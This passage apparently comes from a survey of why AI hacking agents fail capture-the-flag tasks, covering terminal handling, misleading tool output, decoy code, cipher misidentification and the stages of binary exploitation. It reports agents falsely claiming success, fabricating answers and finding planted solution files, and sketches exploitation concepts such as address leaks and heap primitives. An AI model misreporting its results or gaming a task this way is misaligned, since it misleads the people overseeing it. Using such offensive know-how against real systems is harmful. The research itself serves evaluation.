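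*Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports that the same sequence of debugger commands took 573 milliseconds when run step by step in a persistent terminal and 29 milliseconds as a single script. The test used fixed commands and no language model, so these times cover only the overhead of the tools. An agent would save much more time, because it could write one script instead of taking a turn for each command. But a script has to include every command in advance, so an agent that needs to see a value in memory before deciding what to inspect next needs a session that stays open.

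Agents sometimes act as if they have an interactive session when they don't. *D-CIPHER* describes Gemini 1.5 Flash starting radare2, an interactive reverse-engineering program, and then sending radare2's internal commands to the ordinary command tool. A person would type the commands in that order, but the tool ran each one in the Linux shell, not inside radare2. GPT-4 Turbo made similar mistakes. Both models date from 2024.

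A persistent terminal would solve this, but the scaffold then has to determine when to return the output. In DeepRed and in Terminus 2, a widely used command-line scaffold, the agent chooses how long the terminal waits before returning it. If the wait is too short, the agent's next line may arrive while a program is waiting for something else. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Terminus 2 had a `cd` command queued when a database script stopped for confirmation. The script read the command as confirmation and rebuilt the database.

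Yang and colleagues built a tool, Receipt, to prevent such errors. It checks with the operating system ten times a second whether a program is trying to read input. If the program waits for one second without printing anything, Receipt identifies it to the model and gives the last line of output as the likely question. It also holds back any queued text until the model has received the question.

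They tested Receipt with five models from 2024, the largest of which were Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. The 15 tasks were ordinary system administration, not hacking, and in each one a program stopped to ask a question. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 225 attempts per set-up:

| Set-up | Successes | False claims of success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 4.4 million |
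| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 10.4 million |
| Receipt | 176 | 9 | 7.9 million |

Receipt greatly reduced false claims of success but led to only 23 more successes than closed input. Most attempts succeeded without it, so these models could often recover from an unanswered question. The models used more than twice as many tokens with the plain terminal as with closed input, for almost the same number of successes.

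Some scaffolds try to avoid interactive programs. The prompt in *Endless Terminals* (2026) tells the model to use command options that turn off questions. A tool described in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lets the model set a time limit for each command and advises it to run long ones in the background. This works well for a password cracker, which needs no replies, but doesn't help with Countersign, where the agent has to send an answer.

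An agent with a working debugger session still has to know what to look for. *debug-gym* (2025) gave models a live Python debugger for repairing software and found that even the strongest models of the time were far from proficient. It suggests that they had seen too few records of people debugging step by step. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) argues for debuggers that summarize what a program is doing, so that the model doesn't have to work this out from individual values. A summary might save an agent many turns, but exploiting a binary can depend on a single exact address, so the agent would still need the raw values.

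### Current agents

The problem persists in late 2026. Yang and colleagues examined eight widely used command-line agents and scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When no terminal was attached, seven of the eight closed the program's input, which risks the false successes described above. The agents also handled slow commands differently. Claude Code moved a command to the background after 120 seconds, Codex CLI returned control to the model after 10 seconds, and mini-SWE-agent killed the command after 30.

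New models still make mistakes with interactive programs. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Luna had to run five operations on a group of servers in a set order. It sent all five commands at once without the option that skips confirmation. The first command stopped to wait for a reply and read the commands after it as input, so the log showed the operations in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna finished that part of the task without reading the output. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, set the shell to close after any error, so the whole session ended when a later command failed.

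Such waits seem to be rare in ordinary software work. Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls that waited for input in three public collections of transcripts, two of which alone contain about 2.3 million shell calls. Waits are probably more common in CTF tasks, where the target is often an interactive program. Some of the many stalled attempts in Lee and colleagues' study may have been waiting for input, although a command can stall for other reasons. A newer benchmark, *CyberBinGym* (2026), comes closer to real binary exploitation. The agent gets a real program with a security flaw and a repaired version, and has to build a working exploit against a running service.

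The way a scaffold handles input can also change how models rank. When Yang and colleagues ranked eight models from 2024 and early 2025 by how many of the 15 tasks they completed, Llama-3.3-70B came seventh with closed input and third with a plain terminal. Rankings on CTF tasks could change in the same way, especially if many of the tasks involve a live service.

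## Misread tool output and false clues

Once a command has returned, the agent still has to work out what the output means. On Countersign, it could reach a false belief in at least four ways:

- Missing the relevant line: the tool cuts off a long file before the lines that encode the number.
- Taking an error for a result: the agent's script fails to read a number and prints its default value, 0, which the agent then sends as the answer.
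- Accepting a mistaken report: a tool that summarises code describes the byte order wrongly.
- Treating a guess as fact: the agent assumes the usual byte order at step 3 and lists it as established at step 20.

Failure counts don't always separate misread tool output from lack of knowledge. Deng and colleagues, for example, put errors in parsing output and gaps in knowledge in the same category.

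### Long and shortened output

Sometimes the model never receives the line of tool output it needs. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined an agent that searched Linux kernel traces for the cause of a fault. Its scaffold cut long outputs at a fixed point, which destroyed a third of all tool results before they reached the model. Two of the seven agent frameworks the paper surveyed cut output the same way. Logs usually record the shortened text, so someone reading the transcript could blame the model for missing a line it never received.

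Tool output is cut much less often in some other settings. *TurnCost* (2026) found cuts in only 518 of 56,164 outputs from coding agents, though 367 of the 600 transcripts contained at least one. Leaving long output uncut can also cause failures. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 hacking agents on web tasks. One agent tried every user number on an administration page in a single tool call, and the output overflowed the context window and crashed the session.

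Agents also ignore information they have received in full. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed a file with the complete solution in the working directory of general command-line tasks. They tested gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, both from 2025, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. The agents came across the file in 79 to 81 per cent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent.

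Some of the agents may have left the file alone because using it looked like cheating. But when gpt-oss-120b found the file, it used it 18 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 46 per cent at high effort, so inattention probably explains part of the gap.

Surrounding text can also cause mistakes that a model wouldn't otherwise make. *Aegis* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 misused earlier tool output in 25 per cent of failed airline tasks and 67 per cent of failed retail tasks, for instance by picking the wrong item from a list. The model consistently got the same operation right when it was tested in isolation.

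### Errors that look like results

A wrong result misleads agents more when no error message comes with it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), replacing one argument in a tool call with a wrong but valid value raised the error rate by 22 percentage points overall, and by 45 points when the altered call ran without an error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which also studied general tool use, found that the type of fault affected how agents failed more than the choice of model did. Agents that made up answers had typically accepted the faulty data when they first saw it.

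A hacking target can also return a false result. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of that year on a deliberately insecure online shop: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max. A program between the agent and the shop altered certain responses after the shop had processed the request, so the attack had worked but the agent saw a different result. The last two columns show how often agents obtained the evidence and reported the flaw correctly, out of 75 attempts in each condition.

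| Flaw | What the agent saw | Unaltered responses | Altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database command typed into a form (SQL injection) bypasses the login or exposes data | Every recognised injection looked like a failed login or an empty search | 44% | 0% |
| One customer can read another's basket | The first two baskets appeared to be the customer's own | 45% | 40% |
| A login token contains a hash of the password | The first token lacked the hash | 84% | 59% |

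Agents often recovered when they could get true evidence by asking again. In the injection test, they took a median of 14 more actions than under normal conditions but never found proof. They could still have found it by writing the same injection in a different character encoding. The test was harsh, since it is reasonable to conclude from "Invalid email or password" that the login failed.

### Four weaknesses in reverse engineering

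People who write reverse-engineering tasks sometimes plant false clues to slow solvers down. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues studied how agents cope with these and other protections. They presented their paper, *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, at a workshop of the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026.

The researchers took 24 tasks from 15 contests held in 2025. Each was a "crackme", a program that checks whether an input is correct, and solvers could run it without contacting a server. Each agent had up to three attempts at a task and stopped after its first success. They discarded any run in which an agent opened a published solution.

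| Agent | Model | Solved with a decompiler | Solved without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 tasks through its web interface, where the researchers couldn't control which tools it had. Together, the agents solved 21 of the 24 tasks.

Nishizaka and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a loop of three stages. The agent observes the program with its tools, comprehends it by forming hypotheses, and plans what to do next. They sort protections by their effect:

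- Concealment hides code or blocks tools. A "packed" program, for instance, unpacks its real code only when it runs. This mainly disrupts observation.
- Complication makes code harder to follow, for example by translating it into instructions for an invented machine. This mainly disrupts comprehension.
- Misdirection plants plausible but false clues, such as decoy functions or misleading names. This leads the agent to false hypotheses.

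Two people then read the logs of the 41 failures and identified four weaknesses. The total counts each agent with and without a decompiler as two separate set-ups, and a failure could be labelled with more than one weakness.

| Weakness | Meaning | Failures with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Training bias | The agent assumes that the program follows a familiar pattern | 7 |
| Over-trust in observations | It treats tool output or its own hypothesis as fact without enough checking | 13 |
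| Context limitation | It loses track of earlier evidence | 16 |
| Plan persistence | It clings to a failing plan | 26 |

The 13 over-trust labels come from only four tasks, and eight of those labels come from two tasks that had no misdirection. In one of these two, the program was written in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, and ran on a modified interpreter that scrambled the meanings of the instruction codes. The agents were misled by their own assumption that the standard meanings applied, and all of them failed. Some human solvers looked up the interpreter's public source code to find the part that assigns the meanings.

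Some misreadings may also be recorded under other labels. Codex CLI failed one task because it misunderstood how to use the supplied files, but that failure is labeled only as plan persistence.

### A cipher with misleading constants

One task, from Hack.lu CTF, encrypts the input and compares the result with a stored value. Solvers often recognise a cipher by its constants. ChaCha20 code, for instance, normally contains the text "expand 32-byte k". This task's routine has the structure of the XTEA cipher, but its constants and key material resemble those of TEA or of the Salsa and ChaCha family. XTEA is a revision of TEA that mixes in the key differently, so a decryption program for one produces nonsense when used on the other.

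In several attempts, the agent concluded that the cipher was TEA or ChaCha20 and worked on the wrong algorithm. Claude Code and Codex CLI each failed with and without a decompiler, and all four failures are labeled "over-trust". ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved the task in 135 minutes.

An agent could test such a guess by running the program on a known input in a debugger, reading the encrypted value just before the comparison, and encrypting the same input with its own version of the cipher. If the two values differ, the agent's version is wrong, even if the constants look familiar. The program's control flow and data flow were also obfuscated, so this check would have taken some work, and the constants may not have been the only obstacle.

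The same readiness to recognise patterns helps agents on other tasks. Four of the programs contained disguised logic puzzles, such as Kakuro and Nurikabe, and every agent solved all four. Among human teams that solved at least one task in the same contest, only 2 to 7 per cent solved each of the three puzzles with published figures.

### A function that never runs

A KalmarCTF task contained a decoy function. In the decompiler's output, the program appeared to call this function to check the input, but the function never ran. Several agents worked through its logic and derived an answer that satisfied only the decoy.

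Entering that answer into the program would have exposed the mistake. A breakpoint on the function would also have shown that the program never reached it, though the agent would first have had to bypass a debugger check. Claude Code failed this task with a decompiler and solved it in 11 minutes without one.

The labels only partly support the idea that the decoy caused the failures. Only one of the four failures on this task, by Codex CLI without a decompiler, has the over-trust label. The other three have the labels for lost context and plan persistence, so the decoy may have wasted effort without finally stopping the agent. Another task had decoy code as its only protection, and every agent solved it within 12 minutes.

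### Working without a decompiler

Nishizaka and colleagues removed the decompiler and reran all 24 tasks with Claude Code and Codex CLI. The outcome was the same on 20 tasks. Three tasks were solved only without the decompiler, and one only with it. Each of these changes affected just one agent, so 44 of the 48 individual results stayed the same. Claude Code gained two tasks, while Codex CLI gained one and lost one.

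One of the programs that Claude Code did better on without a decompiler relied on C++ exceptions, a mechanism for handling errors. The decompiler's pseudocode hid the register and stack values that the agent needed to follow. Without it, Claude Code read the machine instructions directly and succeeded. According to the logs, agents with a decompiler used it mostly to navigate the program and sometimes never opened it, so the conditions with and without a decompiler often differed very little.

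Four changes are too few to show that decompilers do harm. If changes in either direction were equally likely, there would be a 31 per cent chance that at least three of the four favoured removal. The changes could also be due to luck. An agent that solves a task in 30 per cent of attempts will fail three times in a row about 34 per cent of the time. If two identical experiments each allowed three attempts, the agent would therefore solve that task in only one of them 45 per cent of the time. Nine such tasks among the 48 would be enough to produce about four changes.

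The study shows that over-trust occurs but not how common it is, because only three tasks in the sample contained misdirection. The two raters also settled their disagreements by discussion. The study gives better evidence that these agents can often solve tasks without a decompiler, which they did in 31 of 48 agent-task pairs.

Peng and colleagues found more signs that extra information can mislead agents. When they took six agents running DeepSeek-V3.2 and removed a knowledge base of hacking techniques that the agents could search, three did better. One agent's score rose from 42 to 57 and another's from 83 to 90. It appears from the logs that the retrieved material often didn't match the target and led the agents to the wrong kind of attack.

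### What helps

The most direct way to check a reading of a program's code is to run the program. When Nishizaka and colleagues' agents were given packed programs, the agents let them unpack themselves and copied the real code from memory. The paper describes this approach in two tasks. All the agents solved one but failed the other, the WebAssembly task.

But running the program more often isn't enough. On the harder of their two sets of reverse-engineering tasks, Benkraouda and colleagues found that failed attempts spent more of their time running and debugging the program than successful ones did. Successful attempts moved more often from analysis to writing a solver, a script that calculates the correct input. Writing a solver probably helps because the agent can test its analysis by checking whether the program accepts the calculated input. But failed attempts may have involved more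 debugging because the tasks were harder.

Clearer tool output can also change what an agent does next. In *TurnCost*, some notices that output had been shortened included advice, such as a suggestion to narrow the search. Agents narrowed their next query after 77 per cent of the 468 notices with advice and 44 per cent of the 50 without. The two kinds of notice were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from the situations in which they appeared.

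Checks are most useful when they don't share a source with the claim. If a text search, a disassembler and a decompiler all show the decoy function, their agreement confirms that the function is in the file but isn't evidence that it runs. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this in *When Binaries Talk Back*, using 16 programs with planted evidence for a false claim. Two models drafted 32 reports from the combined output of three analysis tools. A rule that counted each tool's record as separate support accepted the false claim in all 32. A second rule, which first grouped the records by their origin in the program, rejected all the false claims and kept all 32 true ones. The scaffold already had a record of where each piece of evidence came from, which an ordinary CTF scaffold might not have.

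An automatic check of each tool result can catch silent errors too, but it also raises false alarms. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested an LLM judge that saw the results of a consistency check. The judge flagged 82 per cent of runs with a fault and 14 per cent of runs without one. If one run in ten had a fault, about 60 per cent of the alarms would be false. The paper's own scaffold repeats the check once when a result fails.

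Asking the model to separate facts from guesses has had mixed results. Benkraouda and colleagues told agents to keep a ledger of established facts and open hypotheses. On the harder set of about 60 tasks, the solve rate rose from 48 to 55 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 28 to 31 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. It fell from 39 to 34 per cent for GPT-5 and from 34 to 27 per cent for GPT-5.4. Each change is four tasks or fewer, so all of them could be due to chance. The scaffold also did not make the agents keep the ledger.

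Specific warnings may work better. Defenders sometimes set up honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a hacking agent called Rouxii correctly identified honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19 per cent when it did not. An agent that suspected every system would also score well on that measure, but suspicion can hinder an attack. *Rouxii* (2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional human attackers in which those who knew there might be decoys made less progress and spent more effort. Recognising a decoy may not be enough. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on false evidence even after they had named the trap.

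## Failing to understand the target

An agent can run its tools correctly, read all their output, and still not work out what the target does. Suppose the organisers of Countersign had supplied only a compiled copy of the service. A decompiler would show a loop that runs four times, each time printing the lowest eight bits of a number and then shifting the number right by eight bits. An agent could describe that loop accurately without realising that it prints the number's lowest byte first, and so fail to reverse the bytes before answering.

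In other tasks the agent understands the program and finds the flaw in it, but can't turn that flaw into a working attack. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in binary exploitation tasks, whereas they have mostly used reverse engineering tasks to study agents' failure to understand the program.

### Eight stages of reverse engineering

*Reveree*, the September 2026 study by Benkraouda and colleagues, tested four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and five GPT models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4) on 88 reverse-engineering tasks. Of these tasks, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and 61 harder ones came from NYU CTF Bench. Every model ran in the *D-CIPHER* scaffold and had one attempt per task and setting.

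The researchers divided reverse engineering into eight stages, based on studies of how human analysts work. The table shows the share of attempts at NYU tasks that reached each stage.

| Stage | What the agent has done | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Identified the file's format and protections | 100% | 99% |
| Surface mapping | Disassembled or decompiled the program | 64% | 82% |
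| Control flow | Understood the branches that matter | 54% | 54% |
| Algorithm recognised | Spotted the core transformation, such as a loop that combines each byte with a constant | 76% | 46% |
| Algorithm named | Identified it, for example as the RC4 cipher | 44% | 21% |
| Constraints extracted | Stated the conditions a correct input must meet | 49% | 19% |
| Solver | Built something that calculates the input | 81% | 54% |
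| Flag | Submitted the correct flag | 100% | 0% |

Failed attempts were as likely as successful ones to get the control flow right, and more likely to have disassembled the program. But they were less likely to recognise the algorithm or to describe what a correct input looks like. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that comprehension is the bottleneck on hard tasks.

The LLM judge decided only the stages that involve understanding. It was least reliable on constraints, where it agreed with the human expert in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 14 of 15 for control flow and for recognising the algorithm. Its errors probably didn't create the gap between successful and failed attempts. Four of its seven disagreements with the expert came from a single successful attempt, in which the expert credited all four stages of understanding and the judge credited none. Errors like that make the gap look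 smaller.

A more serious problem is that most failures come from hard tasks, whose algorithms are presumably harder to recognise. The stages also record only the understanding an agent showed. Half of the successful attempts never stated the constraints, and at least 32 per cent built a solver without stating them. Some of those agents may have gone straight from the decompiled code to a script that encoded the constraints.

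The pattern was reversed on picoCTF. Agents recognised the algorithm more often in failed attempts than in successful ones (95 against 77 per cent), and the same was true of extracting the constraints (80 against 59) and building a solver (92 against 71). The researchers suggest that many of these easy tasks have shortcuts, and models could recall parts of some flags without seeing the program. There were few picoCTF failures to analyse, but in most of them the agent seems to have understood the program and still missed the flag.

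GPT-5.3 Codex showed a similar mismatch across both sets. With the standard prompt, it had the lowest solve rate of the nine models, 45 per cent, but reached the largest share of stages, 62 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, 62 per cent, but reached 56 per cent of the stages. In the logs the researchers read, Codex wrote working scripts and used its tools well, then stopped before turning the results into a flag.

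### Unfamiliar ciphers and small programs

Models have the most trouble recognising an algorithm when it resembles a better-known one. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 432 reverse-engineering tasks built from 48 encryption algorithms. The best model, GPT-5.4, recovered the flag in 59 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini mistook other ciphers for AES, the most widely used cipher, 306 times, and GPT-5.2 did so 181 times. The models often mistook ARIA, Square and MAGENTA for AES, and these three were among the five hardest algorithms, with average scores of 14 to 16 out of 100, compared with 92 for RC4. Nishizaka and colleagues described the same training bias on a smaller scale.

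Three human experts, working as a team with two hours per task, recovered 90 per cent of the flags on a hard subset of 48 tasks. They also found identifying the algorithm the most difficult part, but they kept several candidates open for longer than the models did and could sometimes solve the task without identifying it. For example, a stream cipher encrypts a message by combining it with a sequence of bytes called the keystream. Someone who can copy the keystream from the computer's memory can decrypt the message without knowing which cipher produced it. Agents sometimes kept trying to identify the cipher when they already had enough to decrypt the message.

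Newer models can understand small programs about as well as skilled people do. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two CTF-style programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored each written analysis on seven points. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs.

| Analyst | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
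| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. The test covered only two small programs, and both were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen the source code. Still, the result suggests that the comprehension gap in *Reveree*, whose newest models are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, is probably narrower for the models of late 2026.

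### What successful attempts do differently

Benkraouda and colleagues also sorted every action into one of six types: triage, static analysis (reading disassembled or decompiled code), dynamic analysis (running or debugging the program), scripting, submitting a flag, and everything else. They then compared solved and unsolved attempts at the NYU tasks using Cliff's delta, which measures how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. Take every possible pair of one solved and one unsolved attempt. Then

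δ = (pairs in which the solved attempt has the higher value − pairs in which it has the lower value) / all pairs.

Suppose scripting makes up 20 and 40 per cent of the actions in two solved attempts, and 10 and 30 per cent in two unsolved ones. Pairing each solved attempt with each unsolved one gives four pairs. The solved attempt has the higher share in three and the lower share in one, so δ = (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. δ would be 1 if every solved attempt had a higher share than every unsolved one, and 0 if neither group tended to be higher.

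| Behaviour | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Moving directly from static analysis to scripting | +0.22 to +0.38 |
| Share of effort spent on scripting | +0.09 to +0.34 |
| Running or debugging the program | −0.16 to −0.30 |
| Analysing the whole program again from scratch | −0.21 to −0.26 |
| Repeating an earlier command | −0.36 to −0.48 |

Failed agents tended to reread the code and rerun old commands instead of writing a solver. Each difference between solved and failed attempts had the same direction across models and prompts, but the two groups overlapped a good deal. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.38 means that the solved attempt has the higher value in 69 per cent of pairs of one solved and one failed attempt.

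Agents may write solvers sooner because they have understood the algorithm, so starting sooner would not necessarily help an agent that hasn't. Such an agent has little choice but to keep reading, because it doesn't yet know what to put in a script. Attempt length also matters, because an agent has more earlier commands to repeat in a longer attempt. The median unsolved attempt at a NYU task lasted 12.2 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for the median solved one.

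Rereading code is not a mistake in itself, either. In the first program that Doria and colleagues used, 86 per cent of the functions that a typical top analyst opened were ones they had already looked at, compared with 8 per cent for the three strongest models. People may need to go back because they can't hold the whole program in mind, whereas a model can keep a small program in its context window. An agent that repeatedly analyses code still in its context has probably run out of ideas.

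Debugging shows the same pattern. In *CREBench*, agents earned full marks in 13.7 per cent of attempts without the debugger, but in only 0.8 per cent of attempts with eight or more debugger calls. *CREBench* interprets heavy debugger use as a symptom of failure. Successful agents used the debugger to check one specific value, while failed ones repeatedly set breakpoints, disassembled code and reran the program without drawing a conclusion.

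Some evidence suggests that changing the behaviour helps. Benkraouda and colleagues tested the ReAct prompt, which makes the agent write out its reasoning before each action, and the Reflexion prompt, which makes it criticise a failed attempt. With either prompt, agents reanalysed the program about a third as often as with the standard one and submitted flags more often. ReAct raised the solve rate on the NYU tasks from 34 to 46 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 28 to 36 per cent for Codex, but only from 48 to 50 per cent for Opus 4.7.

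### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Binary exploitation takes several steps after finding the flaw. Modern systems load a program's parts at random memory addresses, a defence known as address space layout randomisation (ASLR). To redirect the program to a useful function, the attacker first has to make it reveal an address from the current run, which is called an address leak. The attacker then builds a "primitive", a dependable way to read or change chosen parts of memory, and uses it to take control.

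*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) measured how far agents get along this chain. It tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 on 28 tasks from 11 contests held between September 2025 and March 2026. Both models' training data ended before the contests, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each agent had up to three attempts of 60 minutes per task. Two people with at least five years' experience of binary exploitation read the logs of the failures and identified the last stage the agent had completed in each.

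| Stage reached in at least one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Showed that the flaw could be triggered | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The largest drop for both agents comes at the address leak. Neither captured a flag without leaking an address. When they did leak one, Opus 4.6 solved 11 of 15 tasks and GPT-5.3 solved 16 of 18. The leak may matter less than these results suggest, because tasks with an easy leak may also be easy in other ways. The stages are also not a strict sequence, since GPT-5.3 built a primitive in 19 tasks but leaked an address in 18.

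Fujiwara and colleagues found two common patterns in the failures. In the first, the agent tries to go directly from the flaw to full control. In one task, the target was QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, and the flaw was that it used a piece of memory after releasing it. GPT-5.3 exploited this flaw to overwrite a function pointer, which stores the address of code that the program will run. But it had not leaked an address first, so it had no valid one to write there, and the program crashed. The agent had to redesign the exploit and ran out of time.

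In the second pattern, triggering the flaw damages something the agent needs later. Programs take temporary memory from a region called the heap and keep lists of its free blocks. In one task, Opus 4.6 triggered the flaw correctly, but doing so filled part of such a list with garbage, and every later step that used the heap failed. The agent never identified the cause and kept retrying the same approach. Of the seven heap tasks, Opus 4.6 solved none and GPT-5.3 solved two.

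Part of the difficulty is turning a correct plan into exact code. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored the stages separately on 55 binary-exploitation tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 passed the strategy stage on 17 tasks and the implementation stage on none. In a smaller experiment with three kinds of planted error, models traced the error to its origin in 8 of 9 cases with the help of a structured diagnosis, but wrote a precise fix in only 3. POMA gives the model a deliberately minimal scaffold, and only one of 157 attempts by the four models tested reached the flag. These figures therefore understate what Sonnet 5 could do in a good scaffold.

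In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an earlier generation of open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, completed only one or two of 12 private exploitation tasks in ten tries each. The report attributes these failures to too little debugging and too much guessing, the opposite of what the reverse-engineering studies observed. Both explanations could be right, because a decompiler often shows enough to reverse a cipher, but the state of the heap exists only while the program runs.

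Newer models working on real software also find flaws more often than they exploit them. On the 100 tasks in *CyberBinGym* (November 2026), agents showed they had found the flaw by submitting an input that crashed the unrepaired version of the program but not the repaired one.

| Agent | Found the flaw | Exploited the program |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
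| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Real flaws may allow only a crash, so some of these tasks may have no possible exploit. The researchers therefore looked at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. GPT-5.6 got no further than a crash on 2 of them, Opus 5 on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17. In one task, which involved a flaw in the data library Apache Arrow, Opus 5 decided that the flaw only let it read memory and stopped. GPT-5.6 rearranged the input until the flaw also let it write to memory, and captured the flag.

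To choose a technique that suits the target, an agent needs to know details that it may not have checked. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent attacking the Linux kernel for the kernelCTF contest. To place its own data in a block of memory that the kernel had just released, the agent tried two well-known methods. Neither could work, because this version of the kernel allocates the objects they use from separate pools. The agent learned this only from the errors, whereas a trained expert would have ruled out both methods beforehand. It made progress after a person explained the memory layout and suggested another kind of object. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), every agent failed one address-leak task, even when given an input that triggered the flaw.

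Attacks on whole systems fail at a similar point. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) classified 291 failed penetration tests by the phase where the main obstacle arose. Of these, 39 per cent failed at verifying where the system could be attacked, 35 per cent at triggering the exploit, and only 6 per cent at discovering the target.

### Is competence the limit?

Benkraouda and colleagues argue that their agents failed because of limited competence rather than limited resources, although the exit reasons alone would suggest limited resources. Half of the failures ended with the budget spent, and in a quarter the agent gave up. Another 19 per cent hit the limit on planning rounds, 4 per cent ended in tool errors, and 2 per cent timed out or were stopped. These shares varied widely between models. Haiku 4.5 reached the round limit in 45 per cent of its failures, and Opus 4.5 hit errors in 37 per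 cent of its failures.

But as described earlier, raising the budget from $3 to $5 or prompting the agent to persist fixed only 10 to 15 per cent of the failures each change targeted. Raising the limit on planning rounds from 30 to 50 let GPT-5 solve only one of the nine tasks on which it had hit that limit.

These results show that a slightly larger allowance rarely helps. In *CREBench*, even doubling both the rounds and the tokens on ten tasks raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 by less than two points out of 100.

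More time helped a great deal in binary exploitation. When Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit to 120 minutes on unsolved tasks, Opus 4.6's total rose from 11 to 16 of 28 and GPT-5.3's from 16 to 23. Some of those gains may have come from trying again rather than from the extra time. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 exploited about 12 per cent of a set of 20 tasks in a single attempt and 25 per cent in at least one of three. But GPT-5.3 solved 7 of the 12 tasks that it had previously failed three times, which luck alone seems unlikely to explain. Exploits take many steps, so an agent can be on the right path when its time runs out. The hardest heap and kernel tasks remained unsolved.

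The amount of reasoning also matters, though not consistently. On a subset of NYU tasks, Codex's solve rate rose from 24 to 34 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, while Opus 4.7's fell from 52 per cent at the low setting to 45 per cent at the highest. In *CyberBinGym*, GPT-5.6 exploited none of the 20 tasks with reasoning turned off and five with it at maximum, while the average cost per task rose from $2.33 to $31.42. Compared with that increase in cost, going from $3 to $5 is a weak test of whether resources matter.

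The argument is also weak because every *Reveree* attempt used the *D-CIPHER* scaffold. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds on 48 of their hardest tasks. The model recovered 33 per cent of the flags in *D-CIPHER*, 40 per cent in their own scaffold and 52 per cent in Codex. Its knowledge of ciphers can't explain the difference, because the model was the same in all three.

In one case, the task used a cipher called Threefish. In the researchers' scaffold, GPT-5.4 correctly suspected that its mistake was in how it derived the round keys. It wrote several new versions but checked only whether each one's final output matched. In Codex, it had much the same idea, but it tested it by adding print statements and comparing the intermediate values with the decompiled code, and it found the error within a few tries.

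A scaffold can hide even more of what a weak model can do. In the study by Doria and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 out of 7 on the first program when it had to request code through tools, and 6.8 when it received all the decompiled code at once. The strongest models did not improve significantly, probably because they were already fetching the code they needed.

Fujiwara and colleagues also gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest exploitation tasks and let it try again. The success rate per attempt rose from 2 to 26 per cent, and the agents solved five new tasks. The agents had less work to do because the logs recorded the flaw and whatever else the earlier attempts had found. But the researchers credit the new solves to corrected strategy. If they are right, the agents could already carry out a working attack on those tasks but had spent their earlier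 attempts on the wrong attack.

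## Choosing leads and dropping them

When the service in Countersign answers "wrong", the agent has to decide whether its lead was bad or whether it only made a mistake in following it. It can go wrong in three ways:

- Premature commitment: the agent settles on one lead without considering others and sticks with it through repeated failures. For example, it decides that the service has a memory bug and spends the rest of the attempt sending long strings.
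- Abandoning a good lead: the agent gives up its correct reading of the code after one rejected answer, although its only mistake was to send that answer on a new connection.
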